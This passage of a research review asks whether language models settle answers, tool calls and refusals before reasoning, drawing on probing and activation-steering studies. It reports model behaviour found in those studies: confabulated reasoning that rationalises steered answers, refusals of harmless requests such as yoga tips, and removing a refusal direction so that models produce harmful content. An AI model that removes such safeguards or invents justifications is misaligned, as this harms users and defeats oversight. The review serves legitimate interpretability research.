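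Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but a probe for length can succeed by measuring something simpler. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a clear case in a task where the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. A probe on the model's state at the start of its reasoning predicted the total length of the reasoning well. But the model goes through the list digit by digit, so the reasoning gets longer with the list, and the probe only needs to detect the length of the input. The same kind of probe did poorly in a task where the model follows links from one point to another and the length of the reasoning depends on the path. In ordinary chat, a request for an essay gets a longer reply than a question about a capital city, so a probe that can tell the two requests apart will predict length quite well.

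In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) predicted a summary of the entire response from the model's activations for the prompt. The summary was the average of the model's activations over the response. They sampled four responses to each of 500,000 chat prompts from Qwen3.5-9B and trained several predictors, from a linear map to large neural networks. The predictions were accurate and also worked on new kinds of prompts. One version predicted how much the responses to a prompt would differ from each other. On chat prompts, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the observed variation.

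He and Jiralerspong then used the prompt activations of a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the responses of Qwen3.5-9B and of Gemma 4, a model from another company. In both cases the forecasts were only slightly worse. The activations of Qwen2.5-7B can't contain a decision made by Gemma 4, so the rich description of the prompt they do contain is apparently enough to predict much of how another model will respond. Gemma 4 may still plan its responses, but a forecaster can be accurate without access to those plans.

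### Refusals, format failures and low confidence

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, wanted a warning system that could stop a model before it generated anything. They placed a linear probe at the last prompt token, in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. On a validation set, they found the lowest confidence level above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. On new prompts, the probe made a prediction only when its confidence exceeded that level, and otherwise abstained. Its performance therefore includes both how often it makes a prediction and how often those predictions are right.

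They began with multiple-choice questions that the model answered after writing an explanation. When the probe had to make a prediction for every question, it predicted the model's eventual choice 88% of the time on one set of science questions, but did much worse on others, including medical questions. When it could abstain, it made a prediction for an average of 37% of the questions. On 27 classification datasets, they skipped the explanation and used the probe's prediction whenever the probe was confident. This reduced computation by an average of 65% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

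In the refusal tests, the model could decline questions that have no answer or requests that it judged malicious. The probe made a prediction on about 15% of the prompts in one set of questions, about 44% in another, and 83% in a set of malicious and harmless requests. More than 90% of its predictions were right. The higher coverage on the last set is unsurprising, because the prompt told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe could predict refusals by recognising malicious requests.

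Format failures were harder to predict. The model had to answer either in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a structured data format, with specified fields. On the JSON task, the probe made predictions for little more than 8% of the prompts in two datasets and for none in the third. When it did make a prediction, it was right at least 84% of the time.

Low confidence was the hardest target to predict. Ashok and May measured it both by asking the model how confident it was and by calculating how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. For the second measure, they kept only the most and least confident quarters of the responses, which should make the task easier. The probe still made predictions on only about 4% of the prompts.

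These results support claims about some prompts, not about a behaviour as a whole. A probe that is right 90% of the time on 4% of prompts shows only that the model's confidence is predictable for that 4%. Predictions were slightly worse for longer responses (correlation −0.06) and improved with model size across versions with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Probes that read tokens in the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, but accuracy jumped at the final tokens.

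The probe did only about as well as guessing when Ashok and May trained it to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

A model's choice of option B depends only on the model, but whether that choice is right also depends on the correct answer, which the model may have no information about. A model can be certain to choose B when the correct answer is C, and a probe that predicts the choice perfectly does not detect the error.

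A probe can predict that a model will answer wrongly by detecting that the question is hard, even if the model has not settled on any answer. Similarly, a teacher may be sure that a student will get an exam question wrong without knowing what the student will write. Success at predicting correctness is therefore poor evidence of an early decision.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on activations from the last few prompt tokens to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem. Under greedy decoding, a problem counted as solved if the model's single attempt was correct; under majority voting, it counted if the most common answer from five attempts was correct. They compared the probes with two text-only baselines, a classifier based on word frequencies and one based on question length. The table gives the AUC for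 each method, averaged over three sets of maths problems.

| Model and policy | Problems solved | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority of five | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority of five | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
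| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority of five | 58.3% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, majority of five | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning, majority of five | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, majority of five | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beat both baselines in every row but one, where question length alone did better. So the activations usually contain predictive information that word counts do not. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy success is generally easier to predict because a single fixed response has less noise, but in the table it was much easier to predict in one comparison, much harder in another, and about the same in the third.

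A clearer trend appears in the last three rows, where GPT-OSS-20B solved more problems as it reasoned for longer, and its success became harder to predict from the prompt. This may be because longer reasoning leaves more to be decided after the first word. But the baselines lost accuracy too, so the remaining failures were also less related to the question's visible features. Some of the information was still present at the highest reasoning setting, where a small neural network predicted success with an AUC of 0.76.

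Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the probes measure difficulty for humans or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school maths competition, with difficulty scores based on students' results. Linear probes predicted this human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for predictions from word frequencies alone. The models' own success rates were harder to predict, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. But a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted that model's failures better than the actual human scores did, so the probe measures how hard a question is for that model. It can be used to send hard questions to a stronger model, which cut costs by up to 70% in one of their tests, but it does not predict what the model will answer.

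Dong and colleagues also had two targets of this type. They call one "answer confidence", but the label was whether the model's multiple-choice answer was correct. Their probes beat guessing, unlike Ashok and May's probe. The two studies used different questions, models and probes, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* shows how a probe might predict correctness without detecting a decision. An 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about future events, usually with a few news articles in the prompt. A probe on the prompt's activations predicted whether the forecast would be correct with an AUC of about 0.76, roughly the same as a probe that also covered most of the reasoning. But the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe would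 therefore beat guessing even if it only detected whether the articles contained a good candidate answer.

The same paper has better evidence that the answers themselves are settled early. It comes from a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, whose forced and free answers agreed 67% of the time, as mentioned earlier. This is stronger agreement than it seems, because free answers often disagree with each other. Single runs of the smaller model matched its own most common answer 66% of the time at the lowest sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and 30% at the highest.

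The researchers also calculated the probabilities of several possible answers at the point where the model had to answer without reasoning, and measured how spread out they were. They divided the questions into three equal groups by this spread. In the group where the probability was most concentrated on one answer, the model was right 54% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it. Reasoning raised accuracy from 35% to 39% in the middle group, and from 9% to 13% in the most spread-out group. The first group shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction, because the model strongly preferred one answer before reasoning but was still wrong on more than four questions in ten.

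### Probes inside the reasoning

Probes applied during the chain of thought can show when the answer becomes readable from the model's activations. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on the same two large models and the same recall and graduate-level science questions as in their forced-answer tests. These probes pool the activations from all the response tokens so far, using learned weights. On the recall questions, they predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On the science questions, accuracy started near chance and rose gradually.

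An early probe reading can also be wrong about the final answer. In one example, the question was what a short piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. When the reasoning reached the differences between the two versions, both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

Linear probes that read one token at a time did no better than chance in Boppana and colleagues' study, even though Ashok and May predicted many answers with a linear probe on one token. The position of the token may explain the difference. Ashok and May always read the last token of the prompt, whereas Boppana and colleagues needed a single probe that worked anywhere in a long chain of thought, where most tokens probably contain little information about the answer.

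Xu and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on their 12 tasks. Their probe was a small network that predicts the final answer from the activation at one token. In the counting task, where guessing is right half the time, the probe gave the smaller model's eventual answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-, third- and second-last digits, and 0.97 after the last digit. The precise answer became readable only when the model had finished counting or, in the task of following links, had traced a complete path or loop.

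On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, however, Xu and colleagues also found an early signal. They regard it as a vague impression of the answer, partly because the early probe was less accurate than the model itself when answering without reasoning. That comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, which sees one activation, while a model that answers directly can use all its layers and every prompt token. The signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. The researchers skipped it whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens, which was the case for 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the counting problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

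### How task difficulty reconciles the results

The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Many recall questions require little more than retrieving a fact, which a large model can do in its single pass over the prompt. The counting task requires a series of steps, each depending on the one before. When Xu and colleagues made their models answer it without reasoning, the models did little better than guessing. If a model can't compute the answer in one pass, a simple probe can't read the answer from the model's state at the end of the prompt.

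How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the same recall questions on a family of models derived from DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the full model, with 671 billion parameters, the probe was accurate almost at once, presumably because the larger model had memorised more of the answers.

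Some behaviour is only partly predictable before the first word. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict the next moves of GPT-OSS-20B when it acted as an agent. A one-layer probe identified the next move 45.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 50.6% from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. A two-layer probe reached 66.5% after the reasoning. Activations from before the reasoning predicted sequences of five or more moves better than those from after it. The model may start with a rough route and settle its next move while reasoning.

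An intermediate result can also mean that the outcome is still a matter of chance. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained probes on activations from partway through the reasoning to predict the probability of a later behaviour. In every setting tested, the probes did much better than always predicting the average rate.

Comparing studies requires care because the model, the probe and the position usually change along with the task. On Han and colleagues' multi-step puzzles, the probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer was still at chance (18.1%) halfway through the reasoning and reached only 56.9% just before the answer line. On general-knowledge questions, they used a different model and a different probe and found a strong signal for the final answer. They tried a matched comparison, but one of the probes failed to train reliably,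 so they could not say which change was responsible for the difference.

The best evidence that difficulty matters therefore comes from studies that vary the task and keep the rest fixed. Xu and colleagues compared 12 tasks, but these differ in many ways besides the number of steps. The arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues are a cleaner test, because they used the same model, prompt and type of probe for two variables, one that took one step to compute and one that took two. The one-step value was readable before the reasoning began, but the two-step value became reliably readable only during it.

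## Changing final answers and tool calls by steering an early signal

A probe that predicts a model's answer before the reasoning begins also gives a direction in activation space, and researchers can steer the model along that direction to see whether the answer changes. Two studies from 2026 trained such probes and steered with them. Cox and colleagues studied answers to yes/no questions, and Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a reasoning model calls a tool. Steering changed many outcomes in both studies, but neither limited it to the position where the signal was found, so it is unclear where in the response the steering had its effect.

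### Predicting yes or no in five small models

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) on four tasks. The tasks were to determine whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises about an ordering, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. For each task, the researchers built the difference-of-means probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They presented the answers as options A and B in random order and labelled each response by its meaning, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

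The table gives the range across the five models for each task, along with the results of two tests on the written reasoning.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by falsifying the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
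| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These figures are slightly too high, because each comes from the layer that scored best on the same test questions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) acknowledges the same bias in its own probes. With 500 test questions, the bias is probably a few hundredths at most.

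The probe predicts what the model will answer, not just what is true. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B reasoned about anachronisms, it was right only 67% of the time, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A detector of real anachronisms would disagree with the model on a third of the questions, so its AUC would be much lower. However, the probe may be detecting whatever feature of the sentence misleads the model.

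### Removing or falsifying the reasoning

Before steering, Cox and colleagues checked whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 responses with correct answers, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and made the model answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the answer usually forms before the reasoning.

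The test shows that the models can answer without the reasoning, but they may still use it when they have it. In the other test, GPT-5 made small edits to each chain of thought so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the probe is almost perfect and the models barely need their reasoning, these edits changed more than half of the answers in every model, so they usually outweighed whatever the model had computed by the end of the prompt. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but held defeasibly, meaning that later reasoning can overturn them.

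One of the two exceptions is harder to fit into this account. For Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 26 of the 50 answers, about as many as random guessing would. The early signal predicted the answer well, but the model could not reliably produce that answer without its reasoning. The abrupt format may partly explain this. When the prompt asked for a direct answer and its worked examples contained no reasoning, the same model was right 78% of the time.

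### Pushing the answer the other way

Cox and colleagues selected questions the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. They added the probe direction at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best, at strengths from 2 to 20. As a control, they steered at the same strengths in a random direction at right angles to the probe direction, drawing a new one for each question.

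The probe direction changed more answers than the random ones in all cases. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a shorter abstract of the same work that Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso presented at a machine-learning conference, puts the flip rate at over 50%. The full paper says only that steering often flips answers. The weaker wording is safer, because a model that can no longer reason and simply guesses will flip half of its answers to yes/no questions, and the random pushes had roughly that effect at high strengths. The gap between the probe direction and the random ones was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected those models less.

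Guessing can't explain a flip rate well above 50%. A damaged model that always answers "no" could have a high flip rate, but only on questions it originally answered "yes". The most convincing result is therefore a high flip rate in both directions, from adding the vector in one case and subtracting the same vector in the other.

Strong pushes also made many responses unreadable, and the flip rates appear to leave those responses out. Suppose 200 steered runs yield 80 readable answers, and 60 of those have flipped. The flip rate would be 75%, even though only 30% of all runs ended in the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues plot the share of unreadable responses beside the flip rates, and stopped most tests before the maximum strength because of the unreadable responses.

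Unlike the steered group, the control group of 50 random test questions per combination included some that the model had got wrong. Wrong answers are probably easier to change than right ones, so this difference is more likely to have favoured the random directions than the probe.

### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

The steered responses show how the models arrived at the wrong answers. Cox and colleagues had predicted two kinds of failure. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning.

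In *confabulation*, the model invents a premise that supports the steered answer. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally called "telling on people" inappropriate. After weak steering towards "yes", it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable, and concluded that it was appropriate.

In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then called that statement implausible.

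Confabulation suggests that steering did more than damage the model, because inventing a false premise that supports the new answer takes intact reasoning. Non-entailment shows that the answer can change while the reasoning stays correct, so the vector does not work only by changing the reasoning.

Many of the flipped responses, however, fit neither pattern because they had both defects, a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. GPT-5-mini found 108 such responses in a random sample of 200, along with 47 confabulations and 40 cases of non-entailment. It rated the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. When the researchers had it judge the same sample again, the two rounds agreed on 81.5% of the responses. The share with both defects tended to grow with the strength of the push, as one would expect if strong pushes degrade reasoning in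 general, so the clearest evidence for a specific effect on the answer comes from the weaker pushes.

Cox and colleagues suggest that the direction represents general concepts, such as plausibility, which determine the answer when applied to a particular question, rather than something as specific as "my answer is A". To check, they passed the direction through the model's output layer to see which words it would promote. One of the top words for anachronisms was "impossible". The lists for Gemma 2 2B are less persuasive, because "unlikely" for sports and "benefit" for social acceptability appear among fragments such as "fortawesome" and "awtextra".

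### A reasoning model that resists

The five models had been trained to follow instructions, but not specifically to reason at length before answering. Cox and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-OSS-20B, which had been trained to reason this way. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and on every task steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model does most of the relevant computation in its chain of thought, and that its training makes the answer depend more on that text.

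If the model works out some answers while reasoning, that would explain the lower AUCs. But on anachronisms, the probe could decode the answer before the reasoning began, and steering still failed. Either the model didn't use the information the probe found, or the steering was unsuitable, for example because it was applied at the wrong layer. A high AUC doesn't guarantee successful steering in other settings either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared probing and steering on another behaviour, whether a model admits in its reasoning that it has used a hint. Across four types of hint, the size of the steering effect was unrelated to the probe's AUC in every model.

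### Tool calls in two reasoning models

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the benchmarks When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each prompt contains a user's request and a list of available tools. The model reasons, then either calls a tool or replies in words.

A linear probe on the activations from before the first reasoning token predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9. The best probes were in the middle and later layers. Accuracy dipped 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning and recovered towards the end. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern.

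The dip may occur because early reasoning often restates the request, and the activation at a word in the middle of such a sentence may contain little information about the eventual decision. The model can still get that information by attending to the prompt, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model reconsidered.

The high AUC before the reasoning may depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In one example, the user asks for an application's name and version, but the available tools only manage permissions and retrieve projects and analyses. The probe gave a tool call a probability of less than one in a hundred million, and a person reading the prompt would also expect no call. Esakkiraja and colleagues plot the probe's AUC by layer and position without a text-only baseline, so the plots don't show how much the activations improve prediction over the text alone.

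For the steering test, the researchers pushed the models either towards or away from a tool call, using 100 examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. Steering along the decision direction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, while an unrelated control direction flipped none. The table shows the results at the steering strengths the researchers chose for analysing the reasoning, along with the average number of tokens the model used on the same examples without steering.

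| Model and benchmark | Push | Decisions flipped, of 100 | Unsteered reasoning, flipped cases (tokens) | Unsteered reasoning, unflipped cases (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a call | 62 | 420 | 158 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | away from a call | 45 | 537 | 208 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a call | 53 | 431 | 307 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | away from a call | 26 | 442 | 266 |
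| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a call | 21 | 542 | 261 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | away from a call | 11 | 1,062 | 678 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a call | 79 | 716 | 709 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | away from a call | 58 | 623 | 259 |

The highest rates were for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the push had a strength of 30, compared with 12 everywhere else. That model's much lower rates on When2Call may therefore be due to the weaker push rather than the benchmark.

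In all eight rows, the unsteered model had reasoned for longer on the examples that flipped than on those that didn't, although in one row the difference was tiny. If longer reasoning is a sign of a harder decision, steering mostly changed decisions that were already close. The decisions it didn't change were probably more settled, and they best fit the idea that the model chooses before reasoning.

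*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also steered this kind of decision, using a probe direction to correct mistakes by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The steering added tool calls the models should have made and suppressed unnecessary ones.

### Whether the reasoning rationalises the flip

Esakkiraja and colleagues also studied how steering changed the reasoning. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and assigned the change to one of six categories. "Confabulated support" means the model invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify its action. "Constraint override" means it noticed a reason not to act and dismissed it on weak grounds. Other categories cover longer deliberation and visible wavering. The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of the examples, depending on the setting.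 Judges choosing at random would agree 1 time in 6. The paper instead uses a chance rate of 1 in 36, which is the chance that both judges pick one particular category.

When steering pushed towards a tool call, the judges agreed on the category for 161 flipped decisions and classed 156 of them as confabulated support or constraint override. When steering pushed away from a call, they agreed on 88 flips, but classed only four as confabulated support and none as constraint override. Most of these 88 responses contained longer deliberation, wavering, or a fluent argument for the other action. In one case, the user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called the search tool after five sentences. With steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, raised doubts about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and then told the user that the request was incomplete.

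The researchers conclude that the reasoning often rationalises the flip, but their data support this mainly for added tool calls. Even there, the task itself may explain the pattern. If a request lacks details that a tool requires, a model can't call the tool without making them up, and the judges were told to count invented default values as confabulated support. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, so expectations could have influenced their labels.

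### Random directions, unrelated directions and answer tokens

Both studies compared their steering vector with another direction, but the two kinds of control rule out different explanations. A random direction tests whether any disturbance of the same size would change the outcome. This is a fairly weak control, because activation space has thousands of dimensions and a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents. An unrelated direction is a stricter control if it corresponds to something the model represents, because it then tests whether steering along any meaningful direction would change the outcome.

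Neither control can show whether the vector simply makes certain output words more likely. A direction that raises the score of "no", or of the marker that opens a tool call, would easily outperform both controls and change the outcome without affecting any earlier decision.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether steering can change which tool a model calls. They gave the model a request and a list of 15 tools, and started its answer so that the next word had to be a tool's name, with no reasoning beforehand. To switch the model from one tool to another, they took the average activation for requests that need the second tool and subtracted the average for requests that need the first. They added the difference once, at the last prompt token. Across eight models, this switched the call to the chosen tool for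 56% to 78% of 210 pairs of tools. They also tried random vectors of the same length in three of the models, and these switched at most three pairs.

In the last layer, steering worked entirely by raising the score of a word. Steering there can change only the next token, because no later layers remain to carry the effect further. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get". When Wu and colleagues tried to switch a weather request to the news tool, the vector raised the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completed the name as the weather tool. None of the eight models switched between two of these four tools.

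Wu and colleagues also built a second vector from the output layer's weights for the tools' names, designed only to raise the target name's score. In the middle layers of the three models, however, this vector switched fewer calls than the original one. They then removed the original vector's components along the directions that raise the scores of all 15 tool names. In the best middle layers, the remainder still produced 92% to 100% as many switches as the full vector. In the last layer, it switched at most two pairs. So part of the original vector influences the choice of tool before the model turns that choice into a word.

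The experiment does not show whether the activation contains a decision or only information about the request. A separate text encoder given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the model's activations could. In two families of models without instruction training, the activations indicated the right tool even though the models were poor at writing the call.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) tests whether a model calls a tool at all. It fixes the activation's component along the tool-call direction at a chosen value, rather than adding a vector as ordinary steering does. Higher values produced more tool calls in both models tested, but the call rate varied over a narrower range than with ordinary steering, which raised Qwen3-4B's rate to 0.82. Some of the effect of ordinary steering may therefore depend on more than this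 component's value.

### Where the vector has its effect

A vector that is present throughout the response can change the answer even if the model had decided nothing before its first word. It can change the first words of the reasoning, which then lead the model to a different conclusion. It can change which facts the model recalls along the way. It can also leave the reasoning unchanged and affect which answer the model gives at the end.

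The problem is most obvious in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, who steered only after the prompt. The activation at the pre-response position never changed, so their flipped answers can't show what it does. Esakkiraja and colleagues also applied their vector during generation, which leaves the same ambiguity.

Cox and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come from biasing the answer token, and they leave the experiment that would settle this to future work. They reply that the doubt concerns where steering acts, not what the direction represents. The direction comes only from activations before the reasoning, and steering with it makes the model invent supporting premises, which a simple bias towards one answer would not do. Esakkiraja and colleagues also stress that they derive their direction only from pre-reasoning activations.

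These replies make it plausible that the direction represents a concept, such as implausibility, that affects answers, but they don't establish an early decision. A model may use the same concept at many points in a response. If the vector makes every sentence about Lionel Messi seem more or less plausible as the model writes it, the model can end up with false premises and a wrong answer without having chosen the answer in advance. Non-entailment doesn't settle the matter either, because steering that affected only the answer token would also produce it.

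One way to narrow this down is to stop steering before the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses vectors for emotions such as fear and sadness to influence models' choices involving risk. It compares steering only the reasoning with steering every token the model generates. If steering only the reasoning shifts the choices as much, the vector does not need to act on the answer token. Even then, an emotion is not a decision about the answer, and the comparison uses a single, fairly high steering strength.

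The other way is to steer only at the pre-response position. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, did this with two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, using difference-of-means directions for safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of answers to maths problems. They added the vector either at the last prompt token only or at that token and the next few. Steering this briefly often retained much of the effect of steering the whole response. It could even influence whether the final answer appeared in a box or in plain text, although the model wrote out its reasoning between the steering and the answer.

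A change at the pre-response position can thus affect an answer much later in the response. This could happen in two ways. First, the model computes its first token from the altered activation, and a different first token can lead to a different response. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without any further steering. Second, later tokens can attend to the altered activation, so it can influence the answer directly. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments don't distinguish between the two. They steered general properties of a response, which may persist more easily than a choice between yes and no.

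### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would apply the directions from the two main studies separately at the pre-response position, during the reasoning, and at the answer. If steering only the answer flips as many outcomes as steering everything, the original results provide little evidence about early decisions. If steering only the reasoning is enough to flip outcomes, the vector acts through the text or the computation that accompanies it. If steering only the pre-response position flips outcomes, that would be the first direct evidence that this early state can change them. *REACT* (2026) uses a suitable design at a slightly later point. It adds a vector once, early in the reasoning, and does not steer any later position, so the edit can affect the answer only through the model's normal computation.

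Each condition needs its own range of strengths, because one push has to compete with all the unaltered positions. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum strength for a Gemma model was 50 when steering only the last prompt token and 3 when steering every token. Zhu and Zhu derive a rough conversion for a single attention component. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at a set of positions *S* with strength λ. To have about the same effect from a single position *j* in that set, the strength must be

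β = λ × (sum of the attention weights *a*ᵢ over all positions *i* in *S*) / *a*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the attention that a later token pays to position *i*. If there are 20 steered positions and they all receive equal attention, the single push must be 20 times as strong. The formula assumes that the vector barely changes the attention weights, and it doesn't predict which strength will work best for changing behaviour. It does show why one failed attempt at the original strength would prove little.

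If steering the pre-response position flipped answers, researchers could then test whether the altered activation affects the answer directly, through the written reasoning, or both. They could steer that position but supply the reasoning from the unsteered run. If the answer still flips, the activation influences it directly. They could also give an unsteered model the reasoning from the steered run. If the answer flips, the reasoning text alone is enough to change it.

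Even if steering clearly changes the model's behaviour, the model might not have decided anything beforehand. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention component with the other activations held fixed, changing one token's activation can have the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. A strong vector at the pre-response position might therefore work like an extra instruction to answer "no". Replacing the activation with one from another real prompt avoids the artificial values that such a vector can produce, at least at the edited position.

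A failure would also be ambiguous, because a model could form a yes/no answer or a tool decision early but store it somewhere other than the last token, as happened with the intermediate values in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

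## Refusals: what is settled before the first word

People can usually recognise a refusal from its first few words, which suggests that the refusal is determined before the model starts writing. Researchers have found signals at the end of the prompt that predict refusals, and directions in activation space that trigger or prevent them. But a refusal can begin at the pre-response position without being fixed there, because a model that is certain to open with "I'm sorry" or "As of my knowledge cutoff" may still go on to answer the question.

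### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the chat-template tokens after the instruction, the last of which is the pre-response position. For every layer and position, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then kept the direction that worked best for both preventing and triggering refusals.

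Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction from the activations, the models refused less often and produced harmful content. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. In one example, a user asked for three health benefits of yoga, and Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

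Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but the claim of necessity fits some models better than others. After the researchers erased the direction, Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% of a second set of harmful requests, while Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4%. Llama 2's standard system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with that prompt the model can evidently refuse without the direction.

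These results do not show when a model decides to refuse, because Arditi and colleagues intervened throughout the response, like the researchers who steered answers and tool calls, and also intervened in the prompt. They also counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, even if it went on to answer the question. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, point out that the procedure for choosing the direction also depends on stock words, because it scores each candidate partly by the probability of openings such as "I" or "As". Reliance on stock phrases is less of a problem for the evidence from erasing the direction, because a separate classifier confirmed that the models had produced harmful content.

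### Recognising harm and refusing

The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, so the direction could represent that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or both. The yoga reply suggests that the direction at least partly represents harmfulness, because the model described yoga as dangerous as well as declining the request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction, and steered with each. In one test, the model had to reply "Certainly" if an instruction was harmful and "No" if it was harmless, although "Certainly" normally opens a helpful answer and "No" sounds like a refusal. A vector that only makes the model sound as if it is refusing should therefore push it towards "No", while a vector for harmfulness should push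 it towards "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues report that steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. In an online discussion, they said that without the fixed reply format, the outcomes are mixed and a model steered towards refusal may ignore the question and decline to answer.

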